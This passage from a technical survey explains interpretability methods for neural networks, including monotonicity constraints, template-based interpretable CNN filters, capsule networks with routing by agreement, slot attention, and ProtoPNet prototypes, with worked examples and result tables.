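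The construction already appears in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021). As an invented example, let $x_1$ be floor area and $x_2$ build quality, both on a scale from 0 to 4, and let $\lambda = 1$. Suppose training has produced $g = -|x_1 - x_2|$, which lowers the price when area and quality do not match. In the table, quality is fixed at 2.

| Floor area $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
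| $g$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Linear term $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Price $f$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Once the area exceeds 2, $g$ falls, but the linear term rises just as fast, so the price stays constant. In general, $f = 2\min(x_1, x_2)$, which never decreases as either input increases.

The limit has to apply to each slope separately. Limiting the overall length of the gradient, $\sqrt{(\partial g/\partial x_1)^2 + (\partial g/\partial x_2)^2}$, to $\lambda$ is more common, but it would rule out the example, where both slopes have size 1 and the length is about 1.41. Nolte and colleagues enforce the limit on each slope by rescaling the weights. They also replace ReLU with a function that sorts small groups of activations, since a ReLU network with such tightly limited weights cannot even represent $|x|$. The limit also ensures that a small measurement error can change the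 output only slightly. However, the designer has to choose $\lambda$, and the function can never be steeper than $2\lambda$.

They developed the method for LHCb, an experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory that must select in real time which proton collisions to record. Particles that travel unusually far before decaying are especially interesting, but an unconstrained network rejected the ones that travelled farthest. The monotonic network kept them, but lost a few percent of the interesting decays overall. LHCb has since adopted it to select from about 40 terabits of data per second.

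### Penalising violations, then proving that none remain

Liu and colleagues start from an ordinary ReLU network and add a soft constraint, a penalty on negative slopes:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{i \in \alpha} \max\big(0, -\partial f/\partial x_i\big)^2\Big]$$

At each training step they estimate it from 1,024 random points in the input range. A penalty gives no guarantee, so after training they check the whole range. In a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^\top x + b_j)$, each unit is either on ($z_j = 1$) or off ($z_j = 0$), and the slope in feature $i$ is

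$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j a_j\, w_{ji}\, z_j$$

The check searches for the lowest slope among all on-off patterns that some input can produce. This search is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which some variables are continuous (the input) and others are whole numbers (the switches). If the lowest slope is at least zero, the network is monotonic throughout the range. Otherwise, Liu and colleagues multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again.

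The function $f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ is monotonic despite its negative weight. The second unit is on only when $x > 1$, where the first is on too, so the slope can be 0, 2 or 0.5 but never −1.5. The function also has diminishing returns, which a ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot represent. Trained networks also use negative weights. In one of them, about 43% of the paths from monotonic inputs to the output had a negative product of weights.

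The check took under four seconds for 100 hidden units on a 48-core computer, but exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 units. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues split the layers into pairs and require each pair to be monotonic. This guarantees monotonicity but is stricter than necessary, because a network can be monotonic overall even if some pairs are not.

The next table compares the methods on COMPAS, on predicting how many comments a blog post will get, and on predicting loan defaults. The number of parameters is in brackets.

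| Method | COMPAS accuracy | Blog error (lower is better) | Loan accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | 67.3% (23,112) | 0.168 (8,492) | 65.1% (8,502) |
| Penalty and proof | 68.8% (23,112) | 0.158 (8,492) | 65.2% (8,502) |
| Three activation functions | 69.2% (2,317) | 0.154 (1,101) | 65.3% (177) |
| Bounded slope | 69.3% (37) | 0.160 (2,225) | 65.4% (753) |

The differences in accuracy are small, and Runje and Shankaranarayana averaged only the best five of ten runs. The differences in size are much larger. These comparisons include no unconstrained network, so they do not measure how much monotonicity itself reduces accuracy.

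### Trends and averages

Some later methods are easier to add to existing training but no longer guarantee monotonicity. *DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) fits a straight line to the network's predictions as a function of one feature. It then sorts the examples by prediction and penalises each step that is smaller than the line implies.

This penalty can apply even when monotonicity holds. In the example with three house prices, the fitted line rises by €75,000 for every 50 square metres. The second step is only €50,000, so it incurs a penalty even though the price never falls. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line can introduce bias where the true relationship is curved. Their method also compares different houses without holding location fixed, and the formula does not force the line to slope upwards.

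One experiment applied a monotonicity penalty to four networks that predict ride-hailing trips in Chicago, using five features that should increase the number of trips. In 19 of the 20 combinations of network and feature, the best of five penalty weights lowered the mean squared error, by between 1% and 36%. But the results varied a lot with the weight. For one network and feature, the error was 14.4 without the penalty, 12.3 with a weight of 0.2 and 21.0 with 0.4. With this much variation, picking the best of five weights favours the method. The convolutional network's mean absolute error also rose for all five features. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the penalty improves predictions.

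A designer may know more than a direction. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, constrain the shape of a feature's average effect. The partial dependence of a model on feature $x_k$ is

$$PD(x_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(x_k, x_{-k}^{(i)}\big)$$

where $x_{-k}^{(i)}$ stands for the other features of example $i$. To compute it for 100 square metres, one sets every house in the data to that area, leaves everything else unchanged and averages the predicted prices. People normally plot this curve to inspect a finished model, but as *Sensitivity Direction Learning with Neural Networks* points out, a plot only lets them judge the model, not correct it. Claes and colleagues put the curve into the loss:

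$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big\langle \big(PD(x_k) - h(x_k)\big)^2 \big\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the expected curve, and the angle brackets denote an average over chosen values of $x_k$. For the strength of concrete, they used $h(\text{age}) = \phi_0 \ln(\text{age}) + \phi_1$, because concrete hardens quickly at first and then more slowly. The designer chooses the logarithmic form, and $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are learned in training.

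With 25 to 100 training samples, the constraint reduced errors most when data were scarcest. The benefit was much larger when the networks trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and then predicted the strength of older samples. Unconstrained networks did badly on this task, but networks constrained at evenly spaced ages, including ages missing from the training data, did almost as well as when they had trained on all ages. Constraining only at the ages in the training data helped little and sometimes made predictions worse. The pattern was similar when the networks predicted the pH of lakes and rivers from alkalinity and other features.

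However, an average can hide opposite effects. Suppose a model predicts that an extra square metre adds €3,000 to the price of every city home and takes €1,000 off every rural one, and half the homes are rural. The average effect is a gain of €1,000, so the curve rises even though the model is wrong about half the homes. Claes and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest constraining the curves of individual examples in future work.

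### A known direction for an unknown feature

The constraints described so far all apply to named inputs. Researchers have also applied monotonicity to hidden units, hoping to make the learned features interpretable.

Liu and colleagues tested a monotonicity constraint on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks to tell two digits apart, such as 2 and 7, using convolutional layers that reduced each image to two units, A and B. The constraint required that increasing A never lower the probability of a 2 or raise that of a 7, and that increasing B never lower the probability of a 7 or raise that of a 2. They then erased the 5% of pixels that most affected A. Erasing the pixels identified with a constrained network made a 2 look something like a 7, while erasing those identified with an unconstrained network barely changed how the digit looked. The constrained networks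 were about as accurate on normal images and more accurate on deliberately altered ones.

The evidence for readability is a few example images. The constraint gives A a meaning, "evidence for a 2 rather than a 7", but that meaning comes from the names of the two classes. Liu and colleagues needed a post-hoc method, the map of influential pixels, to find out which strokes A responds to.

In *MonoNet*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019) argue more generally that people find linear models interpretable because they know whether raising a feature will raise or lower the output. In an ordinary nonlinear network, the direction can depend on all the other features. Their network has unconstrained lower layers, which learn a small set of features, and monotonic upper layers, which turn these into a prediction. Each learned feature therefore has a fixed direction of effect, so people can reason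 about it separately.

One of their networks used three such features to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. It was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a decision tree and 75.3% for a simple points system. To interpret a feature, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez ranked the training examples by its value and compared the two ends of the list:

| Effect on predicted income | One end of the ranking | Other end |
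|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 lowers it | women who never married | married men |
| Feature 2 | married people | never married, high-school diploma, service job |
| Feature 3 | married people | never married, aged 22 to 29, at most 40 hours a week |

All three features separate married people from people who never married, but each also mixes in another attribute, such as sex, education or age. The direction of feature 1 is certain, but the ranking does not show whether it represents marriage, sex or both.

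Monotonicity cannot prevent such mixtures. Suppose a bird network computes its score for song sparrow as $2s + b$, where $s$ measures chest streaks and $b$ measures how short the bill is. Another network could compute the same score as $u_1 + u_2$, where $u_1 = s + b$ and $u_2 = s$. In both networks, the score increases with every feature. But $u_1$ has no simple name, and the constraint does not favour $s$ and $b$ over $u_1$ and $u_2$.

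Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez note that the last layer of any ordinary network is already monotonic, because it is a weighted sum, sometimes followed by an increasing function. The final-layer features that Wong and colleagues studied therefore had a known direction for each class, yet naming them still required post-hoc methods. MonoNet extends this property to several nonlinear layers, which makes more of the computation predictable but does not identify what the features represent. The 2023 journal version of *MonoNet* more cautiously calls the design a compromise, in which people still have to interpret the features post hoc.

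The direction of effect is also fixed only from the learned features to the output. In an MNIST example, a network mistook a 5 for a 3, and Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez traced the error to one convolutional filter and the part of the image that activated it. They warn that editing that part of the image would have unpredictable results, because the output is not monotonic in the pixels.

### When the inputs already have meanings

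Du and colleagues contrast monotonicity with "more semantically meaningful constraints", but *Multidimensional Shape Constraints* (Gupta, Louidor and colleagues, 2020) describes monotonicity and related constraints as "semantically-meaningful regularizers". A regulariser is anything that discourages a model from fitting noise. Shape constraints, as the paper uses the term, describe how the output responds to the inputs everywhere, regardless of the data. Partial dependence does not qualify because it is an average over the data, so adding more rural homes would change it even if the model stayed the same.

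Several of Gupta and colleagues' constraints involve two inputs. A dominance constraint makes one input matter more than another, such as recent sales over old ones. A trapezoid constraint can make a model rely more on a measurement the more trustworthy that measurement is. For example, a model that predicts clicks on a link should respond more strongly to the link's past click rate if that rate comes from 10,000 views rather than 10. Gupta and colleagues enforce these constraints in lattices, look-up tables that interpolate between their entries, because the constraints then become simple inequalities between entries. They leave ordinary neural networks as an open question.

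The constraints in these examples can be called "semantically meaningful" because "past click rate" and "number of views" have meanings before training begins, and people can check the required relationship against what they know. The description would not fit a constraint on pixels that have no individual meaning.

Liu and colleagues' chest X-ray model predicts disease from an image and four columns of patient data. An increase in age or in the number of follow-up examinations, two of those columns, can never lower the predicted probability. A doctor can understand and dispute either rule, but neither helps explain what the network has detected in the X-ray.

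## Filters and capsules meant to represent object parts

A constraint can help explain what a network has detected in a picture only if it acts on the units that respond to the picture. Du and colleagues' two examples of more semantic constraints, interpretable convolutional networks and capsule networks, both act on these units. The designers restrict how the units can behave and expect the restricted units to represent parts. Neither method requires part labels in the training pictures.

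### Templates for a single peak

In an ordinary network, a filter near the output may respond to both a cat's head and its legs. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) try to make each filter respond to one part of one kind of animal. The filter's feature map, an $n \times n$ grid of activations, should have a single peak when the animal is in the picture and stay near zero otherwise.

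They describe these ideal maps with templates. Because the part can appear anywhere, there is a positive template for each position $\mu$ in the grid. A single negative template describes the map for pictures without the animal. The positive template for $\mu$ has the entries

$$t_{ij} = \tau \max\Big(1 - \frac{\beta d}{n},\ -1\Big), \qquad \tau = \frac{0.5}{n^2},\quad \beta = 4$$

where $d$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from $(i,j)$ to $\mu$. Every entry of the negative template is $-\tau$. The match $m(x, T)$ between a feature map $x$ and a template $T$ is the sum of their products, entry by entry.

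In a 3 by 3 grid, the positive template is 1/18 at $\mu$, −1/54 one step away and −1/18 everywhere else. The table gives the matches for four invented feature maps.

| Feature map | Best match with a positive template | Match with the negative template |
|---|---|---|
| one peak of 9 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| two peaks of 4.5, two steps apart | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 at every position | −0.24 | −0.5 |
| 0 at every position | 0 | 0 |

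The three active maps have the same total activation, but only the one with a single peak has a positive match. To turn matches into probabilities, the method compares each map with those of the other training pictures:

$$p(x \mid T) = \frac{e^{m(x,T)}}{Z_T}$$

Here $Z_T$ is the sum of $e^{m(x,T)}$ over the maps of all training pictures. Suppose there are only two pictures: a bird, whose map has one peak of 9, and an empty room, whose map is zero everywhere. Under the positive template for the peak's position, the bird's map has a probability of 0.62 and the room's map 0.38. Under the negative template, the two probabilities are swapped. The room's map is therefore more probable under the negative template, even though its match with every template is zero.

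### The filter loss and the mask

The filter loss is the negative mutual information between feature maps and templates:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -\sum_T p(T) \sum_x p(x \mid T) \log \frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}$$

Mutual information measures how much a feature map reveals about which template applies. With the constants that Zhang and colleagues chose, all $n^2 + 1$ templates have the same prior probability $p(T)$. They show that the loss is equal to

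$$-H(T) + H(T' \mid X) + \sum_x p(T^+, x)\, H(T^+ \mid X = x)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $T^+$ stands for the positive templates, and $T'$ records only whether a template is positive or negative. $H(T)$ is constant, so training can only reduce the other two terms. $H(T' \mid X)$ is low when the map makes it clear whether the animal is present, which pushes the filter to fire for one category and stay silent for the rest. $H(T^+ \mid X = x)$ is low when the map fits only one position. A map that fits two positions equally well leaves one bit of uncertainty, and a map that fits only one leaves none.

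In practice, training uses a simpler version that assigns each filter to the category whose pictures activate it most. The filter's feature map is compared with the positive template centred on the strongest activation for pictures of that category, and with the negative template for all other pictures. This requires class labels, which a classifier needs anyway.

The network also has a mask, which is separate from the loss. Whenever the network runs, it multiplies each feature map by the positive template centred on its peak, $T_{\hat\mu}$, and sets negative results to zero:

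$$x^{\text{masked}} = \max(x \circ T_{\hat{\mu}},\ 0)$$

The mask keeps only activations less than $n/4$ steps from the peak, or 25 of the 196 positions in a 14 by 14 map. Unlike the filter loss, which is a soft constraint, the mask is a hard constraint because later layers receive only one small patch per filter for any image.

### Parts without names

Zhang and colleagues train filters to represent object parts, such as heads, without labeling the parts. Their loss resembles a sparsity penalty, but it limits where and for which class a filter fires instead of how many filters there are. They assume that a pattern repeated all over an animal is probably a texture, so one that appears in a single place is probably a part.

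The loss does not compare what lies under a filter's peak in different pictures, so a filter that peaked on the beak in one picture and on the tail in the next could satisfy it as well as one that always peaked on the beak. This is unlikely mainly because a filter applies the same weights everywhere, so it activates where the layers below produce similar features. The loss makes a filter more likely to represent one part, but does not guarantee it.

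People assigned part names to the filters after training. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, a longer study of the same method, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) labelled the filters of several trained networks by hand. In a network that recognised horses, 75% of the filters represented the torso. In one for cats, 56% represented the eyes and 33% the nose and mouth. Some filters covered a region without a common name, such as the place where the torso meets the tail.

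### Clearer filters, mixed accuracy

Zhang and colleagues modified four standard networks by constraining the last convolutional layer and adding another constrained layer above it. They evaluated the top layer with two measures. One of them, part interpretability, compares the region covered by the strongest 0.5% of a filter's activations with labelled object parts. It is the proportion of pictures in which the region and the part that best fits the filter share more than 20% of their combined area. If the region and the part are the same size, just over a third of each has to overlap.

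Location instability measures how much the distance between a filter's peak and a landmark, such as the head, varies between pictures. It is the standard deviation of that distance as a fraction of the picture's diagonal. The measure also works for parts without names.

The table shows results on Pascal VOC Part, a collection of photos with animal parts outlined. Each network had to distinguish pictures of one kind of animal from other pictures, and the scores are averages over six animals. Each arrow points from the ordinary network's score to the constrained network's score.

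| Network | Part interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40 → 93.93 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82 → 94.17 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74 → 95.47 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66 → 95.39 |

The filters clearly became more consistent. VGG-16's fall in instability is equivalent to the typical deviation shrinking from about 44 pixels to 30 in a 224×224-pixel picture. But accuracy fell in all four networks, and VGG-16's error rate rose from 1.34% to 4.61%.

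When the networks had to tell the six animals apart, accuracy rose instead. With the usual softmax loss, it went from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16, from 81.93% to 88.03% for VGG-M and from 78.15% to 86.13% for VGG-S. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filters with a clear meaning early in training make later learning easier. The gain could also come from the constrained networks' extra layer, which the ordinary networks in the accuracy comparison lacked. The filter loss may also have helped with this task because it trains each filter directly to separate one class from the others.

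The constrained networks were somewhat easier to mislead with small, deliberate changes to the picture. According to the 2019 study, this is because they rely on parts instead of textures.

### How much the mask does by itself

The same study separates the effects of the mask and the filter loss. It also includes a VGG-16 with an extra ordinary layer. These are the location instabilities on Pascal VOC Part:

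| Version of VGG-16 | Top layer | First constrained layer |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.139 | n/a |
| extra ordinary layer | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| mask only | 0.094 | 0.134 |
| mask and filter loss | 0.096 | 0.126 |

In the top layer, the mask alone produced the whole improvement, and adding the filter loss made the score very slightly worse. The pattern was nearly the same in the three other networks, where the mask alone and the full method differed by 0.002 or less. The top layer receives maps that the mask in the layer below has already cut down to small patches, so its filters probably have few places to activate. In the layer below, the improvement was much smaller, and the loss contributed more of it than the mask.

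The loss had a clearer effect on the activations before masking. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of a filter's activation lay inside the patch that the mask would keep. In VGG-16, adding the loss to the mask raised this share from 37% to 57%. The loss also made filters more specific to one category. With the logistic loss, a VGG-16 filter's peak was on average about 12 times as high for its own category as for others, compared with 3 times without the filter loss.

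So the mask accounts for most of the stability in the top layer, while the loss makes the filters cleaner before masking. The part interpretability scores may also depend heavily on the mask, because the researchers computed them after the mask had removed everything outside the patch. Even with the loss, 43% of the activation in VGG-16 lay outside the patch, so the filters had not become pure part detectors on their own.

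The method has other limits, several of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes one object per picture and is unsuitable for textures. It also gives each category its own filters, so a network for many categories either has few filters for each or needs a very large layer. They did not test residual networks, in which shortcuts carry activations past some layers, because the shortcuts mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map. This omission is serious because most later image networks have such shortcuts.

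### Groups of filters for larger regions

A template with one compact peak suits an eye better than a long neck or the sky. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed the templates and assigned each part or region to a group of filters. The loss rewards filters in the same group for having similar feature maps and filters in different groups for having different ones:

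$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{k} \frac{W_k}{R_k}$$

The similarity of two filters is 1 plus the correlation between their feature maps over the training images. $W_k$ is the sum of the similarities between each filter in group $k$ and every filter in the same group, including itself. $R_k$ is the sum of the similarities between each filter in group $k$ and every filter in the layer.

For four filters in two groups of two, the loss is −1 if all four have identical maps, −1.2 if all four maps are uncorrelated, and −1.33 if the two filters in each group have identical maps that are uncorrelated with those of the other group. A standard clustering method regroups the filters after each pass through the training data, so nobody has to assign them to groups.

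Shen and colleagues compared networks by inconsistency, the entropy of a filter's activation over labelled regions such as head, torso and background. A filter that fires only on heads scores zero. They also measured diversity, the share of the picture the filters cover, since a network could be highly consistent by covering very little. At equal diversity, the new filters were more consistent than filters from ordinary networks or from networks trained with Zhang and colleagues' method.

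The ordinary filters were hardly more consistent than feature maps shuffled at random between pictures. This seems to conflict with the respectable part interpretability of 0.495 for an ordinary VGG-16. The results probably differ because part interpretability uses only the strongest 0.5% of activations, and a filter's strongest responses may be fairly consistent even if its weaker ones are not.

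The comparison also fills in the missing result for a residual network, ResNet-18. Accuracy is in percent:

| Task and network | Ordinary | Zhang and colleagues' method | Groups of filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal, VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 | 97.12 |
| One animal, ResNet-18 | 97.77 | 93.30 | 96.90 |
| Six animals, VGG-16 | 89.71 | 91.60 | 87.51 |

Grouping filters recovers much of the accuracy lost to the templates in the one-animal task, especially in ResNet-18. But with six animals, VGG-16 lost accuracy. Shen and colleagues trained four networks with grouped filters on six animals, and only one was more accurate than its ordinary version, by half a point.

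The groups still have no names, and the designer decides how many there are. On photographs of faces, 16 groups gave more detailed patterns than 8, so the number of groups helps determine what counts as a part.

### Capsules: a vector for each part

A filter's activation at a given position is a single number, so it can represent how strongly a part is present but not also the part's size and orientation. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, replaced single units with capsules, which output vectors. The vector's length represents the probability that a part or object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and orientation.

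A probability cannot exceed 1, so each capsule "squashes" its total input $s$ without changing its direction:

$$v = \frac{\|s\|^2}{1 + \|s\|^2}\, \frac{s}{\|s\|}$$

An input of length 0.1 becomes an output of length 0.01, length 1 becomes 0.5, and length 3 becomes 0.9.

Capsules in one layer predict the outputs of those in the next. Capsule $i$ multiplies its output $u_i$ by a learned matrix $W_{ij}$ to get its prediction for capsule $j$, $\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij} u_i$. The matrix can encode how a part normally relates to a whole, for instance where a head is, given the position and direction of its beak. If the viewpoint changes, the part and the whole change together but the relation between them stays the same, so in principle the network can recognise a familiar object from a new angle.

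### Routing by agreement

A part should belong to one whole, so the network has to decide where to send each capsule's output. It does this by looking for predictions that agree. The input to capsule $j$ is a weighted sum of predictions:

$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, \hat{u}_{j|i}, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}}$$

All $b_{ij}$ start at zero, so each capsule initially divides its output equally among all possible parents. The network computes the parents' outputs $v_j$, adds the agreement $\hat{u}_{j|i} \cdot v_j$ to each $b_{ij}$ and repeats the calculation, usually for three rounds in total.

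Suppose a beak capsule and a wing capsule can each belong to a bird or an aeroplane. Both capsules predict the vector $(1, 0)$ for the bird. For the aeroplane, the beak capsule predicts $(0, 1)$ and the wing capsule predicts $(0, -1)$, so their predictions cancel out.

| Round | Share sent to the bird | Length of bird output | Length of aeroplane output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
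| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0 |

Agreement makes the bird capsule's output longer, so the parts send it more of their output in the next round. If this happened at every level, the active capsules would form a tree connecting parts to wholes. Researchers call this a parse tree, after the diagrams that divide a sentence into phrases and words. The tree would be a very readable explanation if each capsule represented something a person could recognise.

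### What the dimensions of a capsule encode

Sabour and colleagues' network, CapsNet, was shallow. An ordinary convolutional layer fed 1,152 small capsules, which fed one 16-dimensional capsule for each of the ten digits. Training used digit labels to tie each of these final capsules to a digit, but the smaller capsules had no labels. To make the digit capsules describe the digit in detail, a second network, the decoder, was trained to reconstruct the image from the 16 numbers in the correct digit's capsule.

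To find out what each number encodes, Sabour and colleagues changed one number at a time, in steps of 0.05 from −0.25 to 0.25, and looked at how the decoder's drawing changed. One of the 16 numbers almost always controlled the width of the digit. Others controlled the thickness of the strokes, the slant of a part of the digit, the size of the loop of a 6 or the length of its upper stroke. Some controlled more than one feature, such as width and position.

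Changing a number in a capsule's vector visibly changes the drawing, so this is better evidence than a list of pictures that activate a unit. But it is evidence only about the drawing. The network classifies a digit by picking the capsule with the longest vector, so the vector's direction, which is supposed to encode width or slant, has no effect on the answer at that stage. Researchers also chose the names for these properties by inspecting examples after training, and most of the names describe a whole digit. Shen and colleagues point out that the features capsules learn usually do not represent parts or regions.

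CapsNet's error rate on MNIST digits was 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many parameters. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, CapsNet's error rate was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network. When Sabour and colleagues trained on upright digits and tested on slightly rotated, stretched or slanted ones, CapsNet got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%.

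Even in these results, the benefit of routing was uneven. On MNIST without the decoder, three rounds of routing gave an error of 0.35% and one round gave 0.34%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks applied to it. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the varied backgrounds, since capsules do better when they can account for everything in a picture.

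### Looking for the parse tree

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, trained capsule networks with 121 different architectures, many of them deeper than the original, and found no parse tree. If routing builds a tree for each picture, a capsule should have different parents in different pictures. They measured how much its connections varied and expressed the result as an effective number of parents. The table gives averages over ten networks trained on digits:

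| Capsule layer | Capsules still in use | Effective number of parents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 of 16 | 4.5 of 16 |
| 2 | 14.9 of 16 | 1.7 of 16 |
| 3 | 7.0 of 16 | 1.8 of 16 |
| 4 | 5.9 of 16 | 3.8 of 10 |

In the second and third layers, each capsule routed its output almost the same way for every image. Routing varied more in the fourth layer, probably because the digit labels act directly on the layer above it.

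The capsules did not behave like parts either. All 16 capsules in the first layer were active for every picture, although a real part appears in only some pictures. Rotating or stretching a digit changed the lengths of the vectors, when it should have changed only their directions, and the lengths changed more as the distortion increased.

During training, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer became "dead", meaning that their output was close to zero for every picture, and in other networks this reached 84%. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, this happens because the update to a capsule's outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, and the training signal that reaches the capsule is proportional to those weights. Once the activation and the weights are both small, neither can recover. Networks that gave every connection the same fixed weight were more accurate than those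 with routing.

They mainly studied the original routing method, which has many variants. They expect those that use the same formula for the shares to have similar problems, but did not test them all. Other results support theirs. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, examined the five main components that distinguish CapsNet from a convolutional network. They found that routing and the matrices that produce the predictions, both central to the idea of capsules, could make the network less robust. Simple convolutional networks did better, so CapsNet's advantage on distorted digits is not evidence that it had learned a hierarchy of parts.

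### Finding the parts in the first place

Testing whether a network has found the right parts is hard when the correct parts are unknown. In *SynDaCaTE* (2025), Levi and van der Wilk avoid this problem by using artificial pictures in which lines form characters and characters form words. Because a program draws each picture, the position and type of every part are known exactly. Researchers can therefore separately test how well a network finds parts and how well it assembles them into wholes.

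When trained on few images, CapsNet classified objects much less accurately than a modern convolutional network. Levi and van der Wilk then gave both networks the activations of a third network they had trained to locate parts. Both improved, and their accuracy became nearly equal. CapsNet's main weakness was therefore in finding parts, but it was also no better than the convolutional network at combining them, which is the purpose of routing. A network with self-attention, as in transformers, was far better at assembling exact lists of parts. With at least two attention layers, its error was less than a tenth of the other methods' error.

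In *Modern GLOM*, Modi and Rawat (2026) argue that stacking routing layers makes the assignments noisier and the higher-level vectors more alike. They propose representing the relation between a part and its whole by the angle between their vectors, but leave quantitative results to a later paper.

Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) tested a newer approach, based on Slot Attention, on real photographs in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*. Slot Attention represents a picture with a small number of vectors, called slots, which compete for regions of the picture. One version found objects first and then divided them into parts, and another found parts first and then grouped them into objects. Both learned without part labels, by reconstructing the features of an existing image network.

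The first version located only 2.2% of the labelled parts in a test collection, and the second 1.7%. When a version located a part and also found a matching object, it connected the two correctly at least 96% of the time, but these cases covered fewer than 1% of all parts. These figures are not comparable with the part interpretability of Zhang and colleagues' filters, because they use an overlap threshold of 50% instead of 20% and measure how many parts the network finds, whereas part interpretability measures how often each filter matches some part. For example, a layer in which every filter detects heads would have excellent part interpretability even though it misses all legs and tails.

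The slots were useful for describing pictures and answering questions about them, but the original ungrouped features were slightly better at both. The networks evidently learned to divide pictures into regions, but not into the parts that people had labelled. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues point out that the training objective does not favor those parts. A network could represent a chair as one object, as a back, seat and legs, or as many small surfaces, and each division may allow a good reconstruction. Concept labels can specify which division people want.

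## Prototype networks: comparison with training examples

A designer can make a network compare each new picture with pieces of training pictures, rather than name the parts it should find. A birdwatcher similarly justifies an identification by pointing to a photograph in a field guide. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built this comparison into ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) in *This Looks Like That*. Its prototypes are stored vectors, each taken from a patch of a training photograph, and its species scores depend only on how closely the new picture matches them. Training requires species labels but no part labels.

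### From patches to similarity scores

ProtoPNet starts with a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. For a bird photograph, this network produces a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as a patch vector.

To score a prototype $p$, the network measures its distance to every patch vector $z$ and keeps the best match:

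$$g_p = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\|z-p\|^2 + 1}{\|z-p\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a patch at a squared distance of 0.01 scores $\log(1.01/0.0101) = 4.61$, and a patch at a squared distance of 9 scores $\log(10/9.0001) = 0.11$. If these were the only two patches, the picture's score for this prototype would be 4.61, and the farther patch would have no effect.

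### Clusters, projection and the final layer

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes, using the usual cross-entropy loss and two penalties:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p\,\in\,\text{own species}}\ \min_z \|z-p\|^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p\,\in\,\text{other species}}\ \min_z \|z-p\|^2$$

The clustering penalty is low when every training picture has a patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation penalty is low when every patch is far from all prototypes of other species. A prototype for a plain brown wing that many species share would raise the separation penalty, so training favours features characteristic of one species.

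The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training pictures of its species. This hard constraint makes every prototype exactly the feature vector of a real patch, which people can look at.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection leaves confident correct predictions unchanged. With $m$ prototypes per species, projection can lower the right species' score and raise a wrong one's by at most $m\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$ each, where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and limits how far the prototypes move. For ten prototypes, this bound is at least 6.9 for any $\delta$, so the proof covers only predictions where the right species leads by about 14 points or more. The measured accuracy after projection is more informative than the proof.

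The third stage trains the final linear layer, which computes each species' score as a weighted sum of the similarities. The weights start at 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. An L1 penalty then pushes the weights for other species' prototypes towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it lacks a cardinal's head".

### How ProtoPNet recognises a woodpecker

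Chen and colleagues trace the classification of a red-bellied woodpecker in a test photograph:

1. The convolutional layers turn the photograph into 49 patch vectors.
2. One of the species' prototypes comes from a picture of a head. Its best match is the head of the new bird, with a similarity of 6.499.
3. Another comes from a picture of a wing. It matches the new bird's wing, with a similarity of 4.392.
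4. The final layer multiplies the similarities by their weights and adds them up. With weights of 1, the head and wing contribute 10.891 points.
5. The network does the same for the other 199 species, and the red-bellied woodpecker has the highest total.

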